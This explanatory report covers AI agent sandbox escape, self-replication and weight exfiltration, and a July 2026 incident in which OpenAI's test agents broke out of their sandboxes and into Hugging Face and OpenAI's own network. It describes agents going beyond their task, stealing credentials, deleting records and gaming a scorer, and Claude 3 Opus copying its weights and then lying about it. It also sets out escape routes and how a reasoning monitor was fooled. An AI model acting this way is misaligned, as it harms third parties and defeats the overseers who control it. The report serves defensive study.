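The benchmark puts one sandbox inside another. The model works in a container, which runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. A flag is stored in the virtual machine, outside the container. A model that reads the flag has escaped from the container but is still inside the virtual machine. The researchers planted a documented weakness in each of the 18 tasks. Four involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the container software and its settings, and six involve the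 kernel. The model is told that its goal is to escape but not which weakness is present.

In the first round, each model made five attempts at each task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about half of their attempts. They did well on the simpler misconfigurations, which a security professional could exploit in under half an hour. They succeeded 40% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty and solved no tasks at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to make many.

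Within months, Mythos Preview had escaped at least once in all 18 tasks. It had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the earlier models. Marchand and colleagues found that success generally rises with the number of tokens, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the model itself. They are still striking, because the earlier models had never solved the hardest tasks. Mythos Preview failed in 14 attempts, or about one in six if it made five at each task, and the sandbox had stopped responding in all 14. The models caused crashes like these with their own attacks, and in a real system such a crash would probably alert the operator.

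Because the researchers had planted known weaknesses, a perfect score does not mean that Mythos Preview could escape every container. Anthropic reported in April that the model had failed to find any new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. But Green (2026) wrote in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that by late May OpenAI's agents had found a chain of zero-days in the one service through which they could reach the outside world.

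It is also hard to be sure that a sandbox is properly configured. While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found that models had escaped by four unintended routes. Two of these routes relied on default login details the researchers had left in the virtual machine. Ordinary developers could surely make the same mistake, since specialists made it while building a test of sandbox escape.

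### Testing whether models try to escape

An agent that can escape its sandbox may still choose not to. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, tested what Claude models do when they have an easy way out and a reason to take it. Siren is a honeypot that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, places something outside that would help finish the task, and records whether the model tries to get it.

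*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a set of credentials or a simulated internet service. The prompt may add pressure, for instance by describing the task as urgent, but it never instructs the model to leave the sandbox or permits it to use anything outside. A hardened outer sandbox encloses the whole experiment, and the models run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

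The study distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without any reasonable claim to permission. The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 family, reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%, down within a few months from 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic isn't sure what caused the drop but suspects that training models to respect boundaries helped.

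The fall in misuse is relevant to whether Claude has become more trustworthy. But someone designing a sandbox should assume that an agent may probe its limits, since even the best-behaved models did so in a fifth of these scenarios. Neither figure is the probability of an escape in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be tempting. Models might also behave better when they suspect a test. In its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs in about 29% of transcripts that the model had privately considered whether it was being tested.

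### Building a sandbox that holds

A virtual machine usually gives stronger isolation than a container, because the agent does not share a kernel with the host. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance Marchand and colleagues cite, recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. After the July incidents, Anthropic moved its riskiest internal cyber evaluations to stronger isolation. It also has unreleased models try to break out, so that it can patch the flaws they find.

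Limits on outgoing traffic protect other people's systems if the agent gets control of its container. Anthropic now tells outside testers that a cyber evaluation should by default have no internet access, and that the only outside connection should be to the model itself. A capable agent can still get out through a narrow opening. According to Green, OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model in September 2026 after catching an agent using DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach a remote chatbot.

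An agent cannot steal or misuse passwords and access keys that were never in its sandbox, so keeping them out limits what it can do, whatever route it takes. Anthropic makes this argument in its account of how it contains Claude. Willison (2026), who praised that account on his blog, complained that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the products.

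Several independent layers are safer than one, because a single mistake is less likely to defeat them all. Anthropic admitted that at Irregular it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. The filters on its public products would have been a second. Anthropic tested Fable 5's cyber filters on the transcripts and found that they would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

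Monitoring should catch an agent that gets past the other defences. Anthropic has built a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Live monitors of this kind reliably caught the behaviour in the incident transcripts. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's statement that everything was simulated as true. Network traffic is worth monitoring as well, because a connection to a real server is evidence of real access even when the model's reasoning describes the server as simulated.

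Verifying the network settings before every evaluation is the easiest defence and would probably have prevented the Irregular incidents. Anthropic now asks testers to do this. Testers should also first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise can be solved. An agent with an impossible task may look for other things to attack, as the internal research model did when its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. In replays where that model was explicitly allowed to give up, it always did so within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

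Clear instructions help too. Anthropic recommends telling a model that it should not access the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access, which may be false. In the Siren tests, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the prompt described the sandbox and its rules and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. 杨 reported that adding a tool for reporting holes and an automatic check on each command reduced misuse to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

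But a model may not keep following an instruction. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task just before a harmful action, it stopped 90% of the time, compared with only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic says that such measures are no substitute for configuring the sandbox correctly and patching its flaws.

### The harm an escaped agent can do

The people most at risk from an escape may have no connection to the developer or the test. At Irregular, Claude took credentials and customer data from companies that had not agreed to take part, and in the Opus 4.7 incident it also deleted records. By the time of its July report, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

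Throughout these attacks, the models ran on computers their developer controlled. Anthropic said that the evaluations used dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. It could have ended any of the attacks by stopping the run, and it halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. But each run had lasted between about 10 and 34 hours without anyone intervening. The earliest of the three incidents in the July report happened in April, and the fourth incident, from January, went undiscovered until August.

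Shutting down the model does not undo the damage. Stolen credentials keep working until their owner changes them, and the internal research model had planted a remote-control script on one company's system before it stopped, having concluded that the company was real.

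## Weight exfiltration: a copy of the model leaving its developer

*Weight exfiltration* is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights out of its developer's control. It is called *weight theft* when people do it and *self-exfiltration* when the model does it. A developer cannot cancel stolen weights the way a company can cancel a stolen password.

Most experiments in this area study self-replication, which is slightly different from exfiltration. An AI system self-replicates when it sets up another running copy of itself. If it starts that copy on the computer it already uses, it has replicated, but its weights have not left the computer. An open-weight model can copy itself to a computer on another continent without exfiltrating anything, because its developer gave up control of the weights by publishing them. A thief who copies a secret model's weights and never runs them has exfiltrated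 the model without replicating it.

### What self-exfiltration requires

To operate outside its developer's control, a model would have to gain access to its stored weights, move them out of the developer's network, find hardware that can run them, and keep the copy running without anyone stopping it.

A model has no special access to its own weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a model, unlike an ordinary program, normally cannot read and copy its own files. An agent would have to break in like any other intruder, though it may have a head start over an outsider if its developer already uses it for work inside the company.

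A model might instead try to recreate itself by writing code that trains a successor. The same paper explores this, but mainly with tiny models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). To match the original model, a successor would have to learn everything the original learned in training, which for a leading model could mean repeating the whole expensive training run.

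A copy outside the developer's systems also needs inference software and enough specialised chips. The model would have to rent the chips, which takes money and usually an identity, or break into someone else's system, where the owner may notice and switch the chips off. A model that ran unauthorised copies on its developer's own chips (a rogue internal deployment) would not have to transfer its weights out or find other hardware.

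### How long the weights take to move

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, has one terabyte of weights, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can transfer them in about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes about nine days.

The table compares this model with a much smaller one of about 119 gigabytes, the size of the Qwen model that Air, Volkov and colleagues had agents copy between servers in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

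| Outgoing speed | One terabyte | 119 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 26 hours |

A cap on outgoing traffic works as a defence because model weights are far larger than the responses a server sends to users. Those responses are mostly text, and a page of text takes up only a few thousand bytes, so a terabyte holds hundreds of millions of pages. A developer can therefore greatly slow the traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights before users notice. The cap has to apply to individual machines or routes, since a popular chatbot's total traffic may be large enough to hide a copy of the weights.

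A cap only slows the transfer, so someone still has to notice it before it finishes. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, slightly longer than the nine days in the example. An intruder could also shorten the transfer by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the example model would take less than five days to transfer, though it would probably lose some quality. A cap also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

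### Whether models try to copy themselves

The best-known tests of whether a model would try to leave its developer date from December 2024. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, strongly instructed leading models of the time to pursue a goal and let them learn that their developers planned to replace them. Some tried to copy what they had been told were their weights to another server. Fortune (2026) describes a case in which Claude 3 Opus made the copy and then lied about it when researchers posing as its developers confronted it.

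These tests are evidence that a model may choose to copy itself when both its instructions and its situation encourage it to. Because no real weights moved, the tests provide no evidence that Claude could have reached its actual weights on Anthropic's servers.

Other experiments have found the same behaviour under other kinds of pressure. According to Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and others reported in 2024 that they trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In a 2025 study by Zhang and others, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of machines.

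In December 2025, UK AISI reported no evidence that models attempt to replicate spontaneously. This is compatible with the other results, because in each of those experiments the researchers had given the model a reason to replicate. The word "spontaneous" can mislead, though. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, used it for a system that found a plan to shut it down while doing an unrelated task, and then copied itself. Nobody had told the system to copy itself, but the researchers had built the situation to see whether it would.

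Air and colleagues think that current models may have no lasting drive to replicate, but they worry that future models could develop one. Developers are training agents to pursue goals over longer periods, and an agent with a long task does better if nobody shuts it down. The staged tests cannot settle this prediction, since they show only how a model reacts to a particular pressure. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a September 2025 paper in which researchers argued that an agent's objectives, persistence and access to networks matter far more than whether it can start another copy.

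### Copying weights that were already within reach

The first widely known replication experiments, reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), came from Fudan University in Shanghai, also in December 2024. The researchers told agents built on two open-weight models to replicate themselves "as a running instance on the local device". In ten trials each, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded five times and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B nine times.

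Each agent began in a folder that contained its own weights and program files, and it succeeded if it started a second copy on the same device. It still had to work out which programs to start and fix whatever went wrong, sometimes over more than 30 steps. One agent failed because it shut down the server running its own model while trying to resolve a possible conflict between programs. In another test, an agent "avoided" shutdown by leaving a copy behind, but only because the researchers had added code that responded to the shutdown signal by instructing it to replicate.

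The second Fudan study, published in March 2025, tested 32 systems and required each to copy itself into a separate container. The agent had to log in to a service that supplied the container, transfer its files, install missing software and start both the model and the agent program. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded in seven, and a Qwen model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three.

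This was a fuller test of deployment, but the prompt included the login details and both containers were on one physical server. Pan and colleagues said they had mainly used open-weight models because an agent based on OpenAI's o1 could copy its program files but not o1 itself, so the original and the copy would both stop if OpenAI switched off its server. The "red line" they reported the agents crossing was therefore the ability to install and start a model whose files are already available. None of the agents had to take the files from a developer that was guarding them.

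UK AISI's benchmark RepliBench separately tests whether models can obtain money and computing power, exfiltrate weights, deploy themselves on new machines and maintain access to those machines. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks, counting a task as solved if the model managed it at least once in ten attempts. Across UK AISI's self-replication tests, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

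In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models on RepliBench were strongest at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at installing themselves and keeping their access. UK AISI cautioned that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate in reality. The benchmark scores the tasks separately, so a model never has to complete them all in a single attempt, where any mistake can ruin the whole attempt.

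### Breaking into the destination

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research prompted an agent to break into a second server, find login details there and install a working copy of a model. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models could not copy theirs, which were on their developers' servers, so they copied Qwen's instead.

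| Model directing the attack | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |

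Between generations, the models improved mostly at copying the weights. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but transferred the weights in only eight and had a working copy in two. Claude Opus 4.6, nine months newer, transferred the weights in all 35 runs in which it gained control, and 29 of those copies worked.

The researchers also let Qwen3.6-27B spread along a chain of rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After a single prompt, it broke into the next machine, copied itself there and started the copy, which then attacked the following machine. It made three such hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers ended the test. The test shows that a model can move its weights over long distances and start them again without help, at least when nobody is protecting the weights or the destination.

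The destinations were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no further defences, login details stored where the agent could find them, and suitable chips, and the agent knew the address to attack. Air and colleagues think that the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding machines that are powerful enough, reachable and vulnerable. In some runs, agents realised that the weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, instead of copying them from the first server.

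Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested an agent that had to find its own targets. A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine without human help. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, built one around an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics chip, and released it in an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. Over 15 seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended.

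Most devices on a network cannot run a language model, so the worm installed the model only on machines with suitable chips. Copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their questions to the model there. Not every infected machine held a copy of the weights, but the worm still had no central server that defenders could shut down to stop it.

The newest experiments, from October 2026, tested whether a model could do without data-centre chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested small models on cheap devices for Anthropic. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises two further tests. In one, a 26-billion-parameter model split across 15 Android TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens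 per second, or about 43 minutes for 750 words. In the other, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was tested on eight cloud machines imitating Android devices, and in four of five trials it completed the full copying cycle on all eight.

The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, and they were too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server. The software entrepreneur Gregory Kurtzer objected that the experiment therefore involved no self-replication and no hacking, and that Anthropic had engineered it to succeed. He was right that GLM-5.2 did not spread itself. Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged both limits and called the result an upper bound on success in the real world. They also warned that small models might replicate on such devices within months, but this forecast assumes that small models will keep improving at their past rate and so match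 GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

None of these experiments tested whether a copy can stay hidden from people who are looking for it. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no way to hide. Air and colleagues expect large transfers, network scanning and unusual chip use to reveal a replicating agent, although AI companies routinely move large models. Speed may matter more than stealth, since each of Air and colleagues' copies took only 30 to 60 minutes to make.

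The experiments also didn't require any agent to take well-guarded weights from a developer, and the difficulty of that step protects the leading closed models. This may be why companies' safety rules now put less emphasis on models' ability to replicate, even though that ability has improved. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate but removed the ability from those thresholds in 2026, and OpenAI no longer lets it hold up a release. If this is the companies' reasoning, it relies heavily on the stored weights being secure.

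### Weight theft

A human thief has several advantages over a model. A state or a rival company already has money, staff and somewhere to run the copy, and an employee may have legitimate access to the weights.

RAND's 2024 study of weight security is still the source of the terms people use for this problem. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND identified 38 ways of attacking the weights and estimated how feasible each was for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which of these attackers a developer could keep out.

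*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains three of the levels. A developer at SL1 can stop amateurs. SL3 is meant to stop organised cybercriminals and insiders, and SL5 is meant to stop a state that has made the developer a priority target. The scale is useful because "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. A company might keep out every criminal gang and still lose its weights to an intelligence agency.

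According to the same talk, developers do not publicly state which level they have reached, so outsiders can only estimate it. The speaker added that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, but expected developers to increasingly confine weights to data centres. A cap on a data centre's traffic does not protect a copy on a laptop.

People are still working out how to meet the highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first version of the requirements. It aims for security that could "plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known. The word "plausibly" is sensible because outsiders can't test a defence against methods they have never seen.

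There is little public evidence of thefts. The best-known leak was in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights since then. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because copying leaves the original in place, so a developer may not know about a theft, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet.

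*Distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's, is better documented than weight theft and sometimes confused with it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a US warning that six AI companies based in China had used this method on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The original weights stay where they are, and the imitator gets a different model, which may lack some of the original's abilities. The original developer can also interfere by closing the accounts that collect the answers.

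A thief may also want the techniques used to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways of attacking these techniques and proposes a separate set of security levels for them. Some can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, which a limit on outgoing data can't prevent. But a thief who has only the techniques, and not the trained weights, still has to pay to train a model.

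### What the developer can no longer do

When Amazon researchers found a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could suspend the model for everyone and train a new filter before bringing it back. If someone else had been running a copy on their own computers, Anthropic could not have suspended that copy, added a filter to it or seen what people asked it. A court or a foreign government might help if it knows who has the copy, but a thief can duplicate the files many times before anyone acts.

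The person running the copy also doesn't need jailbreaks, because the developer's filters aren't copied with the weights and retraining can remove the refusals. Even without retraining, Air and colleagues got around many of the Qwen models' refusals to break into a server by describing the attack as a hacking contest or a safety test.

The harm from a theft depends partly on how far the stolen model is ahead of those anyone can download. In December 2025, UK AISI cited estimates that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. On those estimates, someone who stole a leading closed model would gain abilities that everybody could have within a year. That lead would matter little to a thief who wants a cheap chatbot, but it could matter a lot to a state that wants to find software flaws before defenders have models good enough to fix them.

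When someone steals a model's weights, the danger also depends on what the thief wants, and governments have some experience of deterring or punishing thieves. A model that exfiltrated itself might not be following anyone's instructions. Air and colleagues warn that once such an agent starts replicating, there is "no single off switch", because every copy has to be found and disabled.

But a model's size limits how easily a copy could keep running undetected. A leading model needs racks of specialised chips, which belong to someone and use a lot of power, so investigators could look for it by checking who owns such chips and where power use is high. A model small enough to hide on household devices would be much harder to find and remove, but also slower and less capable. Better small models and cheaper chips would weaken this limit.

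## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Less than a week later, agents took control of part of OpenAI's research network. This was a serious sandbox escape but not a jailbreak, because OpenAI had switched off the relevant safeguards itself. There is no public evidence that any agent copied a model's weights, but OpenAI has not shown that none did.

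Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from two documents published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is an independent study of how the agents behaved and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

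### How the agents came to share a message board

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone, each in its own container. Many had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally and that could reach the internet. The agents shared one Artifactory login, which let them both read and write files.

On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it relied on Google Drive links the agent could not open. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the material and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and started writing their own.

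By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly using information from this improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at about the same time. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test used another flaw to gain administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to the test, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.

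The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had administrator access, blocked the route they had used and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the message board. The people leading the response did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

### From the test to Hugging Face

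Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and soon had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. By the end of 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

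On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. They later used it as a base for the attack. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' access tokens, which work like passwords, in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's server reveal its files, including credentials. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's workers, the programs that process datasets for the site. OpenAI reported that the agents went from one worker to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging, and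 copied some private data into public datasets.

About 700 agents took part. Many of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents' control ended those runs, but they do not know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company has since closed the routes the agents used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials.

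### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to pass their test. In each ExploitGym task, the agent had to get the flag by exploiting one specified flaw. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of them are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated.

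Hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool a check that did not exist. They hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Interest in the scorer appeared in 97 cases and was the main motive in about 60%. Finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive in about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and an agent might want the records for either purpose. The motives they listed did not include escaping OpenAI or avoiding shutdown.

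Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to join, and one vetoed another agent's plan to email the owner of a private dataset, which it considered social engineering. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Across about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

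### OpenAI's own network

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had worked out that the attacker was an autonomous AI system but did not know which model was involved. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's agents were still running. On 13 July they had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign its login tokens. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model from Astra's family used key material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. Agents also exploited a recently published Linux flaw to take over the machine hosting an Artifactory container. They gained full control of a research cluster (a group of machines managed together) and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

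OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, but much of the intrusion happened after that. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, the secrets were read at 14:43 and the machine was taken over at 15:59. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI began stopping the test at 17:37, three minutes after an agent had solved a task in the intended way.

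On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

### Why this was not a jailbreak

OpenAI had turned off its production filters for these tests and used models that were less inclined to refuse. It asked the agents to exploit software, and nobody had to trick them into it. The agents broke the rules of the task by attacking systems that were not their targets. This was a failure to follow instructions rather than a failure of the safeguards against misuse by users.

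The missing safeguards still made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The incident is therefore better evidence of what these models can do without safeguards than of what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

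Hugging Face could not have known this at first. Willison quotes its early statement that the attacker might have been using "a jailbroken hosted model". That was reasonable, because a victim's logs show the commands an agent ran but don't show whether someone had jailbroken the model or its developer had removed the safeguards.

Safeguards did hinder the defenders. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The Record reported that Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. The filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker, and the same problem leads them to refuse requests from ordinary programmers.

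In one exchange on the message board, an agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. The message worked much like a prompt injection, though no outside attacker had posted it.

### How the agents got past the sandbox

The agents crossed the second boundary repeatedly, mostly by exploiting flaws. The table sorts the main crossings.

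| Date | What the agents reached | How | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in other containers | Wrote notes in Artifactory with a shared login | Misconfiguration |
| 26 May | The internet | Used a flaw to make Artifactory send requests for them | Exploit |
| 26 June | Administrator control of Artifactory | Used a previously unknown flaw in how it renewed login tokens | Exploit |
| 8 July | The internet again | Used another flaw in the rebuilt Artifactory | Exploit |
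| 9 July | The virtual machine around a container | OpenAI has not published the method | Unclear |
| 19 July | The machine under Artifactory, then a research cluster | Used a published Linux flaw and stolen credentials | Exploit |

The message board was a misconfiguration because the shared login worked as OpenAI had set it up, but OpenAI had not considered that agents could use it to talk to one another. The misconfiguration mattered as much as some of the exploits because it made one agent's discovery available to hundreds of others. Tests that give each agent a strong container can still fail in this way if all the containers use the same service.

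Artifactory was also the weak point in the network rules. On 9 July, an agent that had taken over its virtual machine tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's controls blocked the attempt. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI was correct to say that the test gave models no *direct* internet access, but the models could reach a service that had it.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June the on-call staff had decided not to act on one.

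The incident also shows that an agent can act on another company's servers while its model keeps running on its developer's computers. The research model and GPT-5.6 Sol ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. To control Hugging Face's servers, an agent installed a small script that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to it. The servers were running the agents' programs, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were running the models.

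### What is known about the weights

OpenAI's public accounts contain no evidence of weight exfiltration. In its technical report, OpenAI mentioned the research model's weights only when describing the clean-up. It had locked them down by 23 July, and it later moved the saved versions of the model to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

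OpenAI did not say whether agents had reached the weights, though it did say that the incident had no impact on customer data. The clean-up does not settle the question, since a company might replace its keys because it thinks someone has seen them, or as a precaution after an intruder has read 956 secrets. OpenAI has not disclosed whether any of those secrets gave access to stored weights.

There are good reasons to think that no copy of the model left. The agents were trying to pass a test, and a copy would not have helped. The largest download whose size OpenAI gave was a 731-megabyte dataset, and a terabyte of weights would be more than 1,300 times as large. OpenAI has also reported no activity by a copy running elsewhere. But none of this is proof, and the lack of reported activity is weak evidence because a copy could sit unused on a disk.

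Ruling out weight exfiltration would require records of who read the weight files and how much data left the machines that held them, from systems the agents could not alter. OpenAI may have such records, since it carried out a long investigation and hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. It has not said whether those findings covered the weights.

Some messages could be mistaken for evidence of weight exfiltration. One agent told the others to wait while it prepared a "safe exfil", by which it meant taking a dataset related to ExploitGym from Hugging Face. The agents did exfiltrate data, including source code and credentials, but those are not model weights.

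OpenAI also reported that responders shut down six pods (groups of containers) and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created on its systems. A pod could in principle run an unauthorised copy of a model, which would be a rogue internal deployment. OpenAI did not say that any of the six did this.

### What the independent investigators could not examine

Wijk and colleagues cannot supply the missing information about the weights, because the intrusion of 19 July and the extent of the security breach were outside their scope. They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They had no transcripts of the intrusion into OpenAI's network, and the 12 kinds of behaviour they searched for in the other transcripts did not include attempts to reach weights.

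OpenAI's account is the only public source for what the agents did on 19 July, what they were trying to do and where they stopped. OpenAI says they were still trying to complete their test. That fits their behaviour the week before, but a different model carried out part of the intrusion, and no independent investigator has published an analysis of that model's reasoning. It is also unknown whether any agent checked what else the stolen secrets could give access to.

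The gap also slightly affects the earlier period. The investigators worked from a copy of the message board that OpenAI had made on 20 July, by which time agents had enough access to delete or edit messages. Wijk and colleagues thought significant changes were unlikely but could not rule them out. They also said that agents, whose earlier attempts to alter their past transcripts had apparently failed, might have succeeded after 13 July.

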